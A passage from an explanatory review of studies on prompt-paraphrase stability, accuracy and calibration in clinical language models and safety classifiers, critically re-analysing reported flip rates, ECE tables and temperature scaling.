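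The team compared using accuracy alone (*w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 0) with setting both weights to 0.5, which the table calls "joint". They tested three hosted models on their three clinical tasks, with 50 items and three runs for each combination. The flip rate is the share of paraphrases that change an answer.

| Task | Model | Accuracy: accuracy only → joint | Flip rate: accuracy only → joint | Change in accuracy minus flip rate |
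|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.827 → 0.787 | 0.078 → 0.047 | −0.009 |
| Applicability | Llama-4 Maverick | 0.633 → 0.527 | 0.309 → 0.036 | +0.167 |
| Applicability | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.653 → 0.647 | 0.249 → 0.242 | +0.001 |
| Correctness | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.680 → 0.653 | 0.089 → 0.018 | +0.044 |
| Correctness | Llama-4 Maverick | 0.607 → 0.573 | 0.229 → 0.169 | +0.026 |
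| Correctness | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.580 → 0.533 | 0.453 → 0.262 | +0.144 |
| MS subtype | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.833 → 0.840 | 0.073 → 0.082 | −0.002 |
| MS subtype | Llama-4 Maverick | 0.767 → 0.680 | 0.220 → 0.196 | −0.063 |
| MS subtype | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.873 → 0.880 | 0.171 → 0.156 | +0.022 |

The stability term lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine pairs. On average the flip rate fell from 20.8% to 13.4%, and accuracy fell from 71.7% to 68.0%. Two pairs account for 70% of the total reduction in flips, while some of the other reductions are smaller than the variation between runs.

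The last column compares both kinds of run on the objective that the joint runs were supposed to maximise, since *J* with equal weights is half the difference between accuracy and flip rate. By that measure, the joint runs did better in six pairs, one of them only barely, and worse in three. For Llama-4 Maverick on multiple sclerosis, the joint run lowered the flip rate by 2.4 points but also lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, so it scored worse on *J*. The search is evidently noisy. With 50 items, one answer changes accuracy by two points, and a candidate can win because its three paraphrases happened to be mild.

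Kolbeinsson and colleagues mention no separate test set for this experiment, so the scores probably come from the same items that guided the search. This is especially awkward for the two MedAlign tasks. They say they do no parameter tuning on MedAlign because its creators released it only for testing, yet the loop rewrites prompts in response to mistakes on it.

The experiment supports the modest claim that selecting prompts partly for stability usually yields more stable ones. It doesn't show how this affects calibration, because all three models returned labels without the probabilities needed to compute ECE.

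### The largest gain

Llama-4 Maverick's flip rate on the applicability task, which has two labels, fell from 0.309 to 0.036, but its accuracy also fell, to 0.527. The loop may have found a prompt that makes the model give the same label to almost every input. Such a prompt would be very stable, and the model's accuracy would be about 0.5 if the two labels are equally common.

The objective would reward a prompt that always gets the same answer. With balanced labels, a prompt that always gets "Yes" has an accuracy of 0.50 and a flip rate of zero, so *J* is 0.25. This model's accuracy-only prompts average 0.16 and its joint prompts average 0.245, so the loop would have selected the constant answer over either. This would not happen with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose joint prompts score 0.37. Always giving the more common label scores higher whenever the other prompts' accuracy minus flip rate is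 lower than that label's share of the data.

The published mean and spread fit 26, 26 and 27 right answers out of 50 in the three runs. Nearly constant answers would produce such scores, but only if the sample was close to balanced, and Kolbeinsson and colleagues don't report its balance. They call it "stratified", which can mean equal numbers of each label or the same proportions as in the full data.

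The dataset's documentation doesn't settle the matter. In *MedAlign*, Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023) used a text search to match clinicians' general instructions to patient records. For 74% of those instructions, at least one of the top five records was relevant. This figure doesn't measure how often the applicability label is "Yes", but if "Yes" were about as common in the sample, always answering "Yes" would be right about 74% of the time and always answering "No" about 26%. Neither is near the accuracy of 0.527. In that case, the prompt would have made the model consistently wrong on almost half of the items for some reason other than always giving the same answer, which would be no better for a hospital.

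The balance is clearer for the correctness task. Fleming and colleagues report that clinicians accepted 46% of responses on average, ranging from 32% to 65% depending on the model that wrote them. If the sample had similar proportions, always answering "Incorrect" would be right about 54% of the time. The joint prompts were right 53% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B and 57% with Llama-4 Maverick. Since 26% and 17% of paraphrases still flipped the answer, neither prompt always gave the same answer, but one that always answered "Incorrect" would have had a higher *J* than either.

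So the drop from 0.309 to 0.036 is weak evidence that a prompt can become stable and remain useful. Haiku's result on the correctness task is better evidence. Its flip rate fell from 8.9% to 1.8%, while its accuracy fell by less than three points, to 65%, which is well above what a constant answer would probably get.

### Whether better prompts are steadier anyway

A much larger experiment seems to contradict the idea that performance and stability need separate attention. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 12,000 instructions in ten ways each. One model answered all 132,000 versions, and another scored each answer from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had scores that varied less between versions, and the standard deviation of an instruction's scores accounted for 70% of the differences in average score.

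Much of that relationship follows from how the average and standard deviation are calculated. If all eleven versions of an instruction score 95, the average is 95 and the standard deviation is zero. If one version drops to 40, the average falls to 90 and the standard deviation rises to about 16. Any rewrite that does badly lowers the average and raises the spread, and when the average is near the top of the scale, scores have little room to vary. The analysis also compares easy instructions with hard ones, whereas Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared prompts for the same task and found similar accuracy with very different flip rates. Many of the rewrites added irrelevant background, vague qualifiers or typing errors, so they were not paraphrases.

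Xie and colleagues also built a program that adds technical terms and explicit directions to a prompt, for example by turning "fix the code" into a request to debug it against syntax standards. On code generation, this reduced the variance of the scores by 40.7% without lowering their average. Making a vague prompt more specific can therefore sometimes improve stability without hurting performance, but a team would still have to measure the variance to know whether it had.

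### Training for agreement between paraphrases

Changing the model instead of the prompt runs into the same trap. Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned their safety classifiers on sets of paraphrased responses without any human labels. For each set, they compute one target score and train the classifier to move every paraphrase's score towards it. The loss is the average distance,

*L* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*|,

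where *p*ᵢ is the probability that paraphrase *i* is safe and *p̂* is the target. A classifier that gives every response the same score has a loss of zero, so the choice of target matters a great deal.

The obvious training target is the mean score across the paraphrases. If five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95, three are below 0.5 but the mean is 0.55, so training towards it teaches the classifier to call the response safe. Pinneri and Louizos found that the mean often produced the lowest flip rates by pushing scores upwards in this way. For some models, no response remained confidently unsafe, and they describe such a model as robust only "in a trivial sense". Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses with human safety labels, fell by about one point.

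Their alternative chooses the target based on how the scores are skewed. It converts the scores to logits and compares the distances from the median to the upper and lower quartiles. If a few scores are unusually high, as in the example, the target is the 25th percentile, here 0.30. If a few are unusually low, it is the 75th percentile. Otherwise, it is the 40th. With this target, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points in five of the six classifiers and fell by 0.1 points in the other.

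The rule, which Pinneri and Louizos call conservative, is conservative in only one direction. For scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the target is 0.85, although the mean is 0.54. If the classifier detected a threat only in the two wordings with low scores, training would remove the warning.

Sadanandan and Behzadan met a complete collapse when they first trained MedGemma on chest X-ray questions. Their loss penalised only the difference between the answer probabilities for a question and its paraphrase. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the image, and its accuracy fell to chance. They then added a penalty for wrong answers, with equal weight:

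*L* = *D*(*p*, *p*′) + λ[−log *p*(*y*) − log *p*′(*y*)], with λ = 1.

Here *p* and *p*′ are the model's answer probabilities under the two wordings, *D* measures how far apart they are, and *y* is the right answer. With this loss, flips on 158 test questions fell from 23 to 7. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a change well within chance variation. The method needs labelled answers, whereas training the safety classifiers did not.

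An accuracy term doesn't remove every shortcut. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced X-rays with plain grey images and asked the same questions. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma gave the same answer as it had with the X-ray 85% of the time, against 66% for the 4-billion-parameter version. Rewording also changed the larger model's answer on about half as many questions (9.4% against 18.2%). Part of its stability may therefore come from relying less on the image.

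Some remedies avoid this problem. The researchers found a pattern in the smaller model's internal state that tracks how formally a question is phrased, and switched it off while the model ran. The share of questions with a flip fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, accuracy fell by 1.3 points, and the answers depended slightly more on the image. Rewriting every question into one fixed template lowered the share to 12.4%. A perfect rewriter would have lowered it to zero by turning all wordings of a question into the same prompt. The researchers did not measure how either remedy affected calibration.

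### What consistency training did to calibration

Pinneri and Louizos report that their training reduced ECE by up to 40% and see in this a fundamental connection between calibration and consistency. The figures in their appendix are less favourable. These are ECE values on BeaverTails:

| Classifier | Before training | After training, mean target | After training, skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|
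| LLaMA Guard 1B | 0.283 | 0.262 | 0.185 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 0.256 | 0.229 | 0.183 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.483 | 0.444 | 0.423 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.483 | 0.464 | 0.444 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.137 | 0.089 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.101 | 0.127 |
| Average | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.242 |

The largest reduction in ECE is about 35%. ECE rose in both Granite models and nearly doubled in the smaller one. The mean target often gave the lowest flip rates by the study's own measure, but it left average ECE unchanged. If consistency itself improved calibration, the mean target should have the lowest average ECE.

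A simpler explanation is that training with the skew-aware target made the classifiers less confident, which helps a model that was overconfident and harms one that wasn't. The temperatures that Pinneri and Louizos fitted after training are consistent with this. For the LLaMA Guard models, the best temperature fell from 5.0 to about 3, so they needed less correction. For the two Granite models, it fell from about 1 to 0.75 and 0.57. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, so training had left these two underconfident.

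The gain in stability is also less certain than the headline figures suggest. The study averages the flip rates of three confidence bands equally, although nearly all responses fall in one band. The table below shows LLaMA Guard 1B with the skew-aware target. The counts are again estimated from the published percentages.

| LLaMA Guard 1B | Flipped before training | Flipped after training |
|---|---|---|
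| Confidently unsafe | 21 of 28 (75%) | 3 of 41 (7%) |
| Ambiguous | 20 of 26 (77%) | 68 of 147 (46%) |
| Confidently safe | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) | 18 of 1,900 (1.0%) |
| Average of the three rates | 51% | 18% |
| All responses | 57 (2.8%) | 89 (4.3%) |

The average rate fell by almost two thirds, but the number of responses that flipped rose by more than half. After training, paraphrases moved the scores less, but many more scores were close to the boundary, where a small movement is enough to flip a response.

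This model is not an exception, since the share of safe-rated responses whose verdict flipped rose in five of the six models. In ShieldGemma 2B, for example, it rose from 0.8% to 3.6%. Among responses rated unsafe, the share fell in all six models. A developer who cares mostly about "unsafe" verdicts may still prefer the trained models, which also tend to be more accurate. But because the total number of flips went up, the training cannot show that greater stability improves calibration.

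### What temperature scaling cannot change

Pinneri and Louizos also claim the reverse, that better calibration can reduce flips. They recommend temperature scaling to developers who cannot retrain a model, to improve calibration and reduce flips. In their most striking example, ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate in the ambiguous band fell from 50% to 3% at a temperature of 5.

Scaling changed no answers, because dividing a logit by a positive number keeps its sign, so no response or paraphrase crosses 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos prove this in their appendix and confirm it with data. When they split responses at 0.5, the flip rates before and after scaling are identical in all six models.

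What changed is the membership of the bands. A score of 0.99 has a logit of 4.6. Dividing by 5 gives 0.92, which corresponds to a score of 0.72, so a confidently safe response becomes an ambiguous one. The estimated counts for ShieldGemma 9B show the effect:

| ShieldGemma 9B | Flipped before scaling | Flipped after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently unsafe | 7 of 18 | none |
| Ambiguous | 24 of 48 (50%) | 44 of about 1,370 (3%) |
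| Confidently safe | 13 of 2,300 | none |
| All responses | 44 | 44 |

More than a thousand stable responses moved into the ambiguous band and lowered its flip rate, but the same 44 responses flipped as before. The regrouping is useful because all 44 are now in the band a reviewer would check, though the reviewer would have to read well over half of the responses to find them.

Scaling can change verdicts if a developer uses a cutoff other than 0.5 and doesn't adjust it. Suppose a system blocks every response that scores below 0.80. After division by 5, a response needs an original score above 0.999 to pass. This would change verdicts and might change the number of flips, but the developer could get exactly the same result by moving the cutoff instead of scaling the scores.

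The same caution applies to measures based on the size of score changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan present their X-ray training as improving stability because the average difference between the margins of a question and its paraphrase fell from 1.63 logits to 0.33. Dividing every logit by 5 would have achieved the same reduction without preventing any flips. But the training also reduced the number of flips from 23 to 7, which rescaling alone could not have done.

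The cleanest separation of the two properties comes from the later chest X-ray study by Sadanandan and Behzadan, who applied both kinds of treatment to one model. The figures are for PadChest:

| MedGemma-4B | Items with at least one flip | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 74% | 78.7% | 15.9% |
| With adapter | 13% | 91.4% | 11.1% |
| With adapter and temperature scaling | 13% | unchanged | 3.6% |

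Fine-tuning the adapter cut flips by more than four fifths and ECE by less than a third. One fitted number then cut ECE by another two thirds, and every item that had flipped before still flipped. (The study lists an accuracy of 91.0% after scaling, but only because it used 129 of the 861 items to fit the temperature and scored the other 732.)

The size of the first effect depends on the questions. On the larger PadChest sample in *PSF-Med*, a similar adapter lowered the share of paraphrases that flipped an answer from 13.1% to 7.5%. *PSF-Med* also tested a model with adapters on all 34 layers on that sample. Its flip rate was 10.3%, lower than the unmodified model's, but its accuracy was only 40%. In the later study, a model of the same design had an ECE of 26.9%, much worse than the unmodified model's 15.9%. The flip rate and the ECE were measured on different questions, so they only suggest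 that training can make a model steadier and less calibrated at once.

A team with a deployed system therefore needs different fixes for overconfidence and for answers that flip when the prompt is reworded. It can correct overconfidence by fitting a single temperature on a few hundred labelled items. Reducing flips requires a different prompt, a different model or more training, and the team has to check each of these for lost accuracy.

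### Checks before release

Century Health now tracks stability alongside accuracy when it validates prompts for its CHARM system. Whenever the team updates a prompt or evaluates a new model, it runs paraphrased versions of the prompt and measures the flip rate. Highly unstable prompts get additional review before deployment. Kolbeinsson and colleagues don't give the flip rate that triggers this review, and they acknowledge that paraphrases written by a language model may not cover the edits that hospitals and vendors make.

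They recommend adding this check to the usual ones for accuracy, calibration and selective prediction. The same runs also record how often the model gave each label. Comparing those counts with the true labels would require no further runs and would reveal a prompt that is stable only because the model gives the same label for nearly every input.
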